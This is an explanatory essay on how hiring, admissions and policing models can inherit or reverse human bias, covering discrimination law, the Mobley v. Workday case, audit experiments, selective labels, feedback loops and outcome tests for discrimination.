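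Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that a model can likewise rely on a feature, or a combination of features, that is inseparable from a protected characteristic. They also note that British courts treat a decision as direct discrimination if a protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker, even unconsciously. If a model learned to reproduce the decisions of people who marked women down, its results may therefore also amount to treating women worse because of their sex.

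In Britain a defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination, with age as the main exception, so a company could not defend a directly discriminatory model by proving that it predicts well. But few models resemble the swimming pool case. State pension age corresponded exactly to sex by law, while most proxies correlate only loosely with a protected characteristic. Income is a loose proxy because many people in the lender's poorer group earn more than people in the richer one. The second route covers more models, but a claimant would need evidence that the protected characteristic influenced the people who supplied the labels.

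### The American dispute over disparate impact

In the United States, the usual way to challenge a model that causes unintended harm is a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court established such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a standard intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded far more Black people than white people, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII was aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

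Congress wrote a three-step test for disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would work as well with less disparate impact.

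In 1978, the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued guidelines for employers. Under these, a selection method with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. As a rule of thumb, the agencies treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender's approval rates of 93% and 69% were hiring rates, the ratio would be about 74%, and the employer would probably need to show that its method was valid.

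The Justice Department now rejects this approach. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, its Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start choosing people by race to avoid such results. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was racial discrimination.

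The Office therefore wants disparate impact to serve only as evidence of likely intent. An employer would only need to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Anyone suing would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact was available. The Office argues that turning down an alternative strongly suggests intent only when the alternative has no drawbacks, because a drawback would give the employer an innocent reason to refuse.

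*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this view. The Office of Legal Counsel lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related. These closely resemble the requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in 1971. The Office replies that Duke Power was a suspicious case, regardless of what the trial court found. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. This history may well explain why the result was just, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on hidden intent.

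Under the proposed standard, an employer could nearly always call a model fitted to past performance reviews rational, even if the reviews were prejudiced, because the model will almost always have some statistical connection to them. The standard would also protect an employer who carefully masks intentional discrimination by picking features because they have a plausible business reason. The best hope for someone suing would be to find an alternative. With access to the data, an expert could refit the model without a suspect feature and check whether it predicts as well.

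Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson responded to the Office in November 2026. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the Office has no evidence that disparate impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also object that the Office ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions that applied and upheld the doctrine.

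Their point about the text seems strong to me, since Congress expressly provided for disparate-impact claims in 1991 and the three steps do not require proof of intent. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss. New Haven did throw out an exam because of the race of those who passed, though we cannot tell from one case how often employers do this. The Supreme Court also warned, in a 2015 housing case, that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

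So far, the opinion has changed government practice more than the law. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. People can still bring private claims and claims under state law, and the article adds that some states have moved to strengthen their laws.

The EEOC has also sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the agency has already rescinded several documents on voluntary affirmative action. If the hiring guidelines are withdrawn, employers will lose the government's standard instructions for checking a model, but rejected applicants will still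 be able to sue.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, the man behind the lawsuit against Workday, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued in 2023, and his claims show how much depends on whether the law requires intent:

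| Mobley's claim | Must he prove intent? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Yes | Dismissed in 2024, but he may ask to restore it if evidence of intent emerges |
| Disparate impact by race | No, under *Griggs* and the 1991 law | Going ahead |
| Disparate impact by age | No | Going ahead |
| Disparate impact by disability | No | Going ahead |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the distinction between using an effect and foreseeing it when it dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but Judge Lin ruled that being aware of an effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley could still pursue his disparate impact claim, because his many rejections, their timing and his allegations about biased training data made it plausible that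 the tools were responsible. Judges take the allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish that they were true.

The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Three more people joined Mobley as named plaintiffs and added claims about sex discrimination and violations of California law.

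On 22 June 2026, Lin let the California claims proceed, along with one plaintiff's claim that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The illness claim is about proxies, and it doesn't require that anyone at Workday intended to identify sick people. Workday denies wrongdoing and told Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, that its technology considers only job qualifications and no protected traits. Even if that is true of the features, some of them could still be proxies for protected traits.

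The Justice Department's opinion came out less than two weeks before that ruling. It doesn't bind Lin, but Workday could use its arguments to fight the race claim. They would be less useful against the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside the separate law on age discrimination. Workday has argued that this law protects employees but not applicants. Lin rejected that argument, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company take the question straight to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

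The parties now dispute whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse the proposed nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of people, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers switch on and configure the tools themselves and make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them.

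Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications to most employers end in rejection or silence, so such a feature could favour younger people even if older applicants reported similar outcomes from both groups of employers. The relevant comparison is how often applicants of different ages got through with the features on and with them off.

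That comparison may be hard to make. According to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, so their expert could not analyse it, and the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. A company that doesn't record age can truthfully say that it never used age, but the missing data also make an age disparity harder to detect. Applicants' graduation dates might allow a rough estimate of their ages.

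Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone, or whether they learned employers' prejudices from past decisions, as Mobley alleges.

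## How bias in human decisions passes into a model

Mobley's allegation relies on an argument that critics of machine learning often make. It has four premises:

1. Past human decisions were partly discriminatory.
2. A model trained on those decisions learns the discrimination.
3. The records do not show which differences between groups are unfair.
4. Any standard for correcting the model comes from people, who may be biased too.

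The conclusion is that harmful bias is hard to remove. The first two premises explain how bias gets into a model, and the other two explain why it stays there. Bias can also get in in other ways, such as when the data include too few people from one group, so a model could be unfair even if this argument failed.

### Experiments with invented applicants

An employer's files rarely prove that it discriminated. If it interviewed fewer Black applicants than white ones with similar qualifications, its recruiters may have noticed something relevant that isn't in the files. Researchers avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications and randomly assigning each one a name that suggests the applicant is Black or white.

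For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the applicants' qualifications can't explain a large difference in how employers responded.

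Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Applicants with white-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés per callback, compared with about 15 for those with Black-sounding names. Having a white-sounding name raised the callback rate by the same amount as eight more years of experience would.

Good qualifications also seemed to help Black applicants less. For résumés with white-sounding names, the callback rate was 8.5% for weaker résumés and 10.8% for stronger ones. For those with Black-sounding names, the rates were 6.2% and 6.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained to predict these callbacks might therefore learn to give Black applicants lower scores overall and less credit for their qualifications.

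The experiment has limits, most of which Bertrand and Mullainathan point out. A callback is not a job offer, newspaper advertisements are only one way to find work, and some employers may not have noticed the names. A name may suggest social class as well as race. To check this, they compared callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship.

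In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Companies contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. This gap was proportionally much smaller than the one in the earlier experiment. That doesn't prove discrimination has declined, because very large companies may always have been less biased than the firms that advertised in newspapers.

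They applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so they could also compare companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants, and expected to be wrong about only about one of them. Most of the others seemed to discriminate mildly. On average, companies contacted men and women equally often, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women.

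The first premise is therefore true of large American employers as a group, but we can't infer much from that about any one employer's records. The decisions of one of those 23 companies would contain much more discrimination for a model to learn than those of a typical company. For sex, the result would also depend on which companies' records the designers combined. A model trained on data from all 108 companies might learn no overall preference, while one trained at a single clothing chain might learn to prefer women.

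Screening software could have made some of these decisions, but it probably doesn't explain why some companies discriminate more than others. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website.

### The program at St George's

St George's Hospital Medical School in London provides clear evidence that bias in human decisions can pass into a model. In the 1970s, its staff read every application and chose about a quarter of the applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wanted to save time and make the choices more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues selected applicants and wrote a program to imitate their decisions.

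Franglen kept adjusting the program until 1979, when its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, as Lowry and Macpherson (1988) recount in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Franglen wrote the rules himself instead of letting a computer fit them, but like someone training a model on the label "chosen for interview", he wanted the scores to match past decisions.

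The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average for being women, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant twice, changing only race and sex. Lower scores were better. The white man scored 19, which was good enough for an interview, while the non-white woman scored 37 and would have been rejected. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

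Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In a report published in February 1988, the commission found that the school had discriminated. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed only about 500 people a year, so it may have wrongly turned away up to one person for every eight it interviewed. The school accepted that the allegations were proven and changed its admissions procedures, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the record of debates in Parliament.

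*A Blot on the Profession* says that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The school's administrators had taken the program's close match with the panel as proof that it could replace people. But a program that reversed 60 wrongful refusals by the panel and copied all its other decisions would still have agreed with the panel on about 97% of applicants, so a high rate of agreement can't show whether a program discriminates.

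The school had other chances to notice the bias. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and found nothing wrong. In 1984 the administrator, William Evans, raised concerns about discrimination, and his manager told him to keep them confidential.

The program made the discrimination easier to prove, because anyone who could run it could measure the penalties. Selectors at other schools left no such evidence, though they may well have discriminated more. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. A later study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after the researchers adjusted for qualifications and some other factors.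 A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names.

### The same prejudice with different labels

The St George's case supports the second premise for programs that predict people's decisions. Many models instead predict outcomes, such as how well people perform after they are hired, and can behave very differently.

Suppose an employer gets applications from two equally skilled groups, A and B. In both groups, skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The manager can judge an applicant's skill perfectly in conversation but never writes it down. The manager is prejudiced and hires people from group A if their skill is above 0.5, but people from group B only if it is above 0.7. As a result, the manager hires 50% of A and 30% of B. The only useful feature in the records is each applicant's group.

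The model has no information about skill, so if the label is "was hired", it will give everyone in a group the same score. That score is the share of the group that the manager hired, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. With a cut-off of 0.4, the model will accept everyone in A and no one in B. This is a worse result for B than the manager's decisions, since the manager hired the most skilled people in B. Real models have more features and rarely produce such an extreme result, but a cut-off can widen a gap between groups in the same way.

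Now suppose the label is performance at work, that performance depends only on skill, and that the employer measures it accurately. The employer has these labels only for people the manager hired. Labels that exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. The people hired from A have skills between 0.5 and 1, averaging 0.75, and those hired from B have skills between 0.7 and 1, averaging 0.85. The model will therefore score everyone in A at 0.75 and everyone in B at 0.85, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it will accept everyone in B and no one in A.

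Both scores are too high, because the average skill in each group is only 0.5. B's score is further off because the manager was stricter with B, so only its most skilled members ended up in the data. The manager's prejudice against B has therefore biased the model in B's favour.

The employer might also use everyone's records and enter a performance of zero for people it never hired. In A, where half the applicants were hired, the average would then be 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. In B, where 30% were hired, it would be 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255, so the model would favour A again.

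| Label | People in the training data | Score for A | Score for B | Group the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was hired | All applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Performance | Only those hired | 0.75 | 0.85 | B |
| Performance, with zero for those not hired | All applicants | 0.375 | 0.255 | A |

A little algebra shows that these results don't depend on the particular numbers. If the manager hires people from a group only when their skill is above t, then:

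share hired = 1 − t

average performance of those hired = (1 + t) / 2

average performance, with zero for the rest = (1 − t)(1 + t) / 2 = (1 − t²) / 2

As the manager becomes more prejudiced against B, t rises for that group. The first and third quantities fall and the second rises.

Selective labels are common outside hiring too. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital gets test results only for the patients it tests. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem in many other fields, including child welfare, policing, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

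### When models inherit bias and when they reverse it

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that the same pattern holds much more generally. Their main example is a police officer deciding which pedestrians to search for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. Some facts about each pedestrian go into the records (X), some are visible only to the officer (U), and R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband and 0 if not. The officer searches someone when:

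E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the chance that the person is carrying contraband, given everything the officer knows, and c is the cost of a search. The number τ (tau) measures prejudice. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, the officer searches white pedestrians when the chance is at least 30% and Black pedestrians when it is at least 20%.

Rambachan and Roth's first theorem covers models that predict whether a search will find contraband and that learn only from people whom officers searched. Greater prejudice against Black pedestrians among the officers either lowers the risk that such a model assigns to Black pedestrians or leaves it unchanged. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It happens because prejudiced officers search many Black pedestrians who don't look suspicious, and most of those searches find nothing, so the recorded searches of Black pedestrians find contraband less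 often.

The proof relies on the fact that raising a bar raises the average of everyone above it. A prejudiced officer lowers the bar for searching Black people, so the average risk of those searched goes down in the records. A prejudiced manager raises the bar for hiring them, so the average performance of those hired goes up. In both cases, the model becomes more favourable to the group that suffered the prejudice.

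The other two theorems show that the model inherits the bias when it predicts either of the remaining labels in the table. If it predicts whether officers would search someone, more prejudice in the past leads to higher scores for Black pedestrians. The same happens if it predicts whether officers would both search someone and find contraband, a label that counts everyone they didn't search as innocent.

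The theorems compare models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions. They don't imply that a reversed model is fair, or even that it favours the disadvantaged group overall. For example, if skill in group B ranged only from 0 to 0.8, the manager's hires from B would average 0.75 and the model would score both groups equally.

Reversal can also hurt a group that an employer tried to help. If the manager had lowered the bar for B to 0.3, people hired from B would have averaged 0.65, and a model trained on their performance would have favoured A.

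### What reversal depends on

The reversal happens only if the decision-maker knows something useful that the records leave out. The manager in the example could judge skill perfectly, but real recruiters may be much worse at it. If the manager's impressions were unrelated to skill, the people hired from each group would average 0.5 in skill, and a model trained on their performance would treat the groups equally.

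*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that recruiters have this skill. If they did, people who passed stricter screeners should have had better outcomes than people who passed more lenient ones, but they did not. The paper also describes models trained to choose candidates likely to be hired. These models' scores tended to track later performance ratings and promotions more closely than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters. This supports the idea that the label matters, although being hired still depends partly on human judgment.

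Reversal also requires an accurate label. Employers often measure performance by managers' reviews, and a manager who is prejudiced when hiring may also be prejudiced when reviewing. This can cause label bias, an error in the labels that differs systematically between groups. In the example, marking everyone in B down by 0.1 would make the groups' scores equal, and marking them down by 0.2 would put B at 0.65, below A's 0.75.

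The result also depends on the form of the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth assume that a prejudiced decision-maker can still tell who is promising within each group but applies a different standard to each. They show that random errors don't change the result, provided the errors are unrelated to the unrecorded facts and follow a suitable distribution. But some managers may not assess people from a group they dislike at all. If the manager had picked 30% of group B by lottery, those hires would have averaged only 0.5, and the model would have favoured A. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on judging one group less accurately, might lead to different conclusions.

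The model must also have each person's group as an input, or be able to infer it from other features. If designers remove the group from the data, reversal may or may not still occur.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems in a simulation using records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. The records cover more than four million stops and 350,000 searches, and include the officer's stated reason for each stop, such as a suspicious object. Rambachan and Roth kept only the stops in which officers searched a Black or white person, and used half of them to estimate how likely each person was to be carrying contraband, counting the officer's reason as evidence.

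They then changed the records as if officers had never made half of the remaining searches. By setting different thresholds for Black and white people, they created several sets of records, in which Black people made up between 80% and 95% of those searched. Finally, they trained new models that could not use the officer's reason. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model trained on search results put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the models trained on the other two labels put more.

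The simulation shows that reversal can occur with realistic features and limited data. Rambachan and Roth built in the kind of prejudice their theorems assume, so the simulation can't be used to determine how New York's officers were actually biased.

The second premise is therefore too broad. A model is likely to learn discrimination if it predicts the biased decisions themselves, or outcomes that biased people recorded. If it predicts an accurately measured outcome, past prejudice may have little effect on its predictions, or may even make them favor the group that faced the prejudice.

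### How inconsistent decisions can help

A model trained on a label that usually passes on human bias can sometimes avoid that bias if the people it learns from are inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) models a screener who chooses between two types of candidate for a job test. The screener prefers one type, although the other is more likely to pass. Sometimes a random influence, such as the weather or a football result, leads the screener to choose the other type.

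Suppose 60% of the disliked type would pass the test and 30% of the preferred type would. The label is 1 for candidates who took the test and passed, and 0 for everyone else. If the screener picks the disliked type with probability q, the model's scores will be:

disliked type = q × 0.6

preferred type = (1 − q) × 0.3

If q is 10%, the disliked type scores 0.06 and the preferred type scores 0.27, so the model will always choose the preferred type. The disliked type does worse than under the human screener, who chose them one time in ten. If q is 40%, the scores are 0.24 and 0.18, and the model will always choose the disliked type, as it will whenever q is above one third.

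When one type is much better than the other, the model can learn this from less noise. If the pass rates were 90% and 10%, the turning point would be only 10%. Cowgill compares the screener's lapses to accidental experiments, because they show what happens when the screener makes a different choice.

Noise helps less than these examples might suggest. At q = 40%, the disliked type's score is only a third higher than the other type's, although its pass rate is twice as high. Cowgill shows that only a screener who chose at random would remove the distortion entirely. If the two types were equally good, which is an important case for anyone worried about discrimination, the turning point would be 50%, so a model trained on a screener with any preference at all would copy that preference.

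Using test results as the label would help more. The model would then learn only from candidates who took the test, and their results would eventually show the 60% and 30% pass rates even if the screener rarely picked the disliked type. This works because the screener's lapses in Cowgill's model are unrelated to a candidate's ability.

Cowgill also warns engineers against judging a model by how closely it fits past decisions. Consistent people are easier to imitate, so models tend to fit their decisions most closely, but models are also most likely to copy bias from them. The 90–95% correlation at St George's partly reflected its selectors' consistency.

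### Feedback loops in policing

Once people act on a model's scores, their actions affect the records it learns from next. This is a particular problem in policing, where a crime that no officer sees and nobody reports leaves no record, so a street without patrols can look safer than it is. Treating those missing records as zero crime is like recording zero performance for applicants the employer never hired.

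Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

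They then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm was based on models of earthquake aftershocks and treated a recorded crime as a sign that more would soon follow nearby. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Even so, it would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

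The records were already lopsided, so the algorithm produced that result without a feedback loop. To study the effect of a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. Over the simulated year, the algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated on the places it had already picked.

The Markup (2021), a news outlet, notes that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for police. Critics also objected that the company didn't predict drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. Lum adds that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates, because extra patrols would make even representative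 records unrepresentative.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a mathematical model. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball to decide which area to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. An area with more balls gets more patrols, which find more crimes and so add more balls.

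If crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols never correct a bias in the early crime records. Suppose area A has 90 of the first 100 recorded crimes only because police used to spend more time there. A's share of patrols will eventually settle at a value that depends partly on luck but is probably close to 90%.

Ensign and colleagues prove that even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B will end up with all the patrols, although a fair split would give it only about 52%.

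That result would take a very long time to appear, though. Suppose again that A starts with 90 of the 100 records. In percentage terms, B's records grow only a tenth faster than A's, so on average A's would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting number (9¹⁰) before B caught up. A police force following this rule would keep its old bias for as long as it was likely to use the rule, unless it discarded old records.

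The urn grows lopsided because the police count the crimes they discover without adjusting for how often they patrol each area. Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some of these crimes out of the count, in proportion to each area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%, the police would leave out 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, both areas then add records at the same rate when crime is equally common in each. In the researchers' simulations with Oakland data, this moved the patrols close to the correct shares.

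Reports from residents also weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If the police give reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula gives A a long-run share of 46.4%, close enough to the correct 47.6% that most of the distortion disappears. This assumes that residents report crime as reliably in one area as in another. Lum and Isaac doubt that, since people who distrust the police may be less likely to call them.

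Evidence from real patrols is scarcer. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a randomised trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, and chance determined whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used reported crimes rather than arrests. The researchers found no significant difference between the two methods in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested.

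Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment of maps makes the comparison more credible. The comparison can only show whether the algorithm did worse than human analysts, who may have been biased themselves. The trial also lasted less than nine months in each division, and a feedback loop might take longer to become visible.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It found feedback loops both in an algorithm like PredPol's and in simpler methods that send patrols to places with many past crimes. The algorithm amplified bias faster than the simpler methods but was fairer and more accurate on average. In most simulations that used all crime records, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, especially downtown.

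## Why the records do not show which differences are unfair

An employer that suspects its manager of prejudice may want to correct its records before training a model on them. To do that, it must know how much of the difference between the groups came from the manager. According to the third premise, the employer can't learn this from the records.

### Two histories behind the same records

In the earlier hiring example, the manager hired 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The people hired from A had an average performance of 0.75, and those hired from B averaged 0.85. At least two different histories could have produced these figures.

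One is the history given earlier, in which skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups but the prejudiced manager sets a higher bar for B.

In the other case, the manager hires anyone from either group whose skill is above 0.5, but the groups differ in skill. Group A is the same as before. In group B, 30% of applicants have skill levels spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, and the other 70% are below 0.5.

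| | Prejudiced manager | Even-handed manager |
|---|---|---|
| Bar for A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bar for B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of B with skill above 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| Share of B hired | 30% | 30% |
| Average performance of those hired from B | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The employer couldn't tell these histories apart even by reading every file, because in both the performance of B's hires is spread evenly from 0.7 to 1. It would need to know the skill of the applicants the manager rejected, which nobody recorded.

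The fair correction is different in each case. If the manager was prejudiced, the employer should lower B's bar to 0.5, the same as A's. It would then hire half of B, and the extra hires would average 0.6 in skill. If the manager was even-handed, both groups already face the same bar, and hiring half of B would mean taking people below 0.5. If the weaker 70% of B are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the extra hires would average about 0.43, and the employer would be turning away more skilled people from A.

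In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus point out that many different causal accounts can produce the same data, so data alone usually can't identify the right one. For example, if an applicant's country affects both their religion and their chance of getting a work visa, the visa records could look the same whether or not officials pay attention to religion.

The employer can still tell from its records that at least 30% of B have a skill above 0.5, because it hired them and they performed well. But if it assumes nothing about the people it rejected, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the general problem of what investigators can learn about a model's accuracy and fairness when they see outcomes for only some people.

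### Comparing the people who were selected

Investigators have long tried to work around the missing outcomes by studying the people who were selected. The economist Gary Becker proposed one such method, now called the outcome test. He reasoned that if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably held the minority borrowers to a higher standard. An investigator who applied this test to our employer would see that B's hires outperform A's and conclude that B faces a higher standard. The investigator would reach this conclusion whether the manager was prejudiced or even-handed, and would be wrong in the second case.

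The test can mislead because the average among people above a bar depends on both where the bar is and how far above it they are. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. If officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. This looks like a lower bar for searching Black drivers, though the officers used the same bar for everyone. To find the bar, an investigator would need to look at the people who only just cleared it.

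The problem can arise even without the gap in B's skills between 0.5 and 0.7. Simoiu and colleagues also constructed two situations with smooth distributions of risk. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. In the first situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of guilt is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. The researchers suggest that the second situation could arise because innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously, which makes them harder to distinguish from guilty people.

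Records can be more informative if the investigator makes an assumption. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. Gaebler and Goel prove that if one group is selected less often and its selected members also do better, it must have faced a higher bar. The proof assumes that the fraction of B's members at each skill level, divided by the fraction of A's members at that level, either only rises or only falls as skill rises.

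If our manager was prejudiced, the groups have the same skills and the ratio is 1 throughout, so the condition holds. If the manager was even-handed, it fails:

| Skill | Share of A | Share of B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 1 |

The condition tends to hold when decision-makers find it about equally hard to judge people in each group. Gaebler and Goel found that it held approximately in data on lending, the bar exam for lawyers, reoffending and police searches, and that departures of the size they saw rarely made the test's result wrong. But the data used for these checks had some of the same gaps. For example, the lending data included repayment only for people who had received loans.

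They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people when deciding whom to search, and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have implied that about a third of the agencies treated white people worse than Black people. Their results are useful evidence, but they depend on an assumption about people the police never searched.

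### Measures of fairness

Engineers often check a model with a numerical measure of fairness. Three are especially common:

| Measure | What must be the same in each group | Does it need the true outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people the model selects | No |
| Equal error rates | The share of suitable people it rejects, and the share of unsuitable people it accepts | Yes |
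| Calibration | The average outcome of people with the same score | Yes |

When scores are probabilities, a stricter version of calibration requires them to be accurate in each group. For example, 70% of the group A applicants scored at 70% must turn out to be suitable, and the same must be true for group B.

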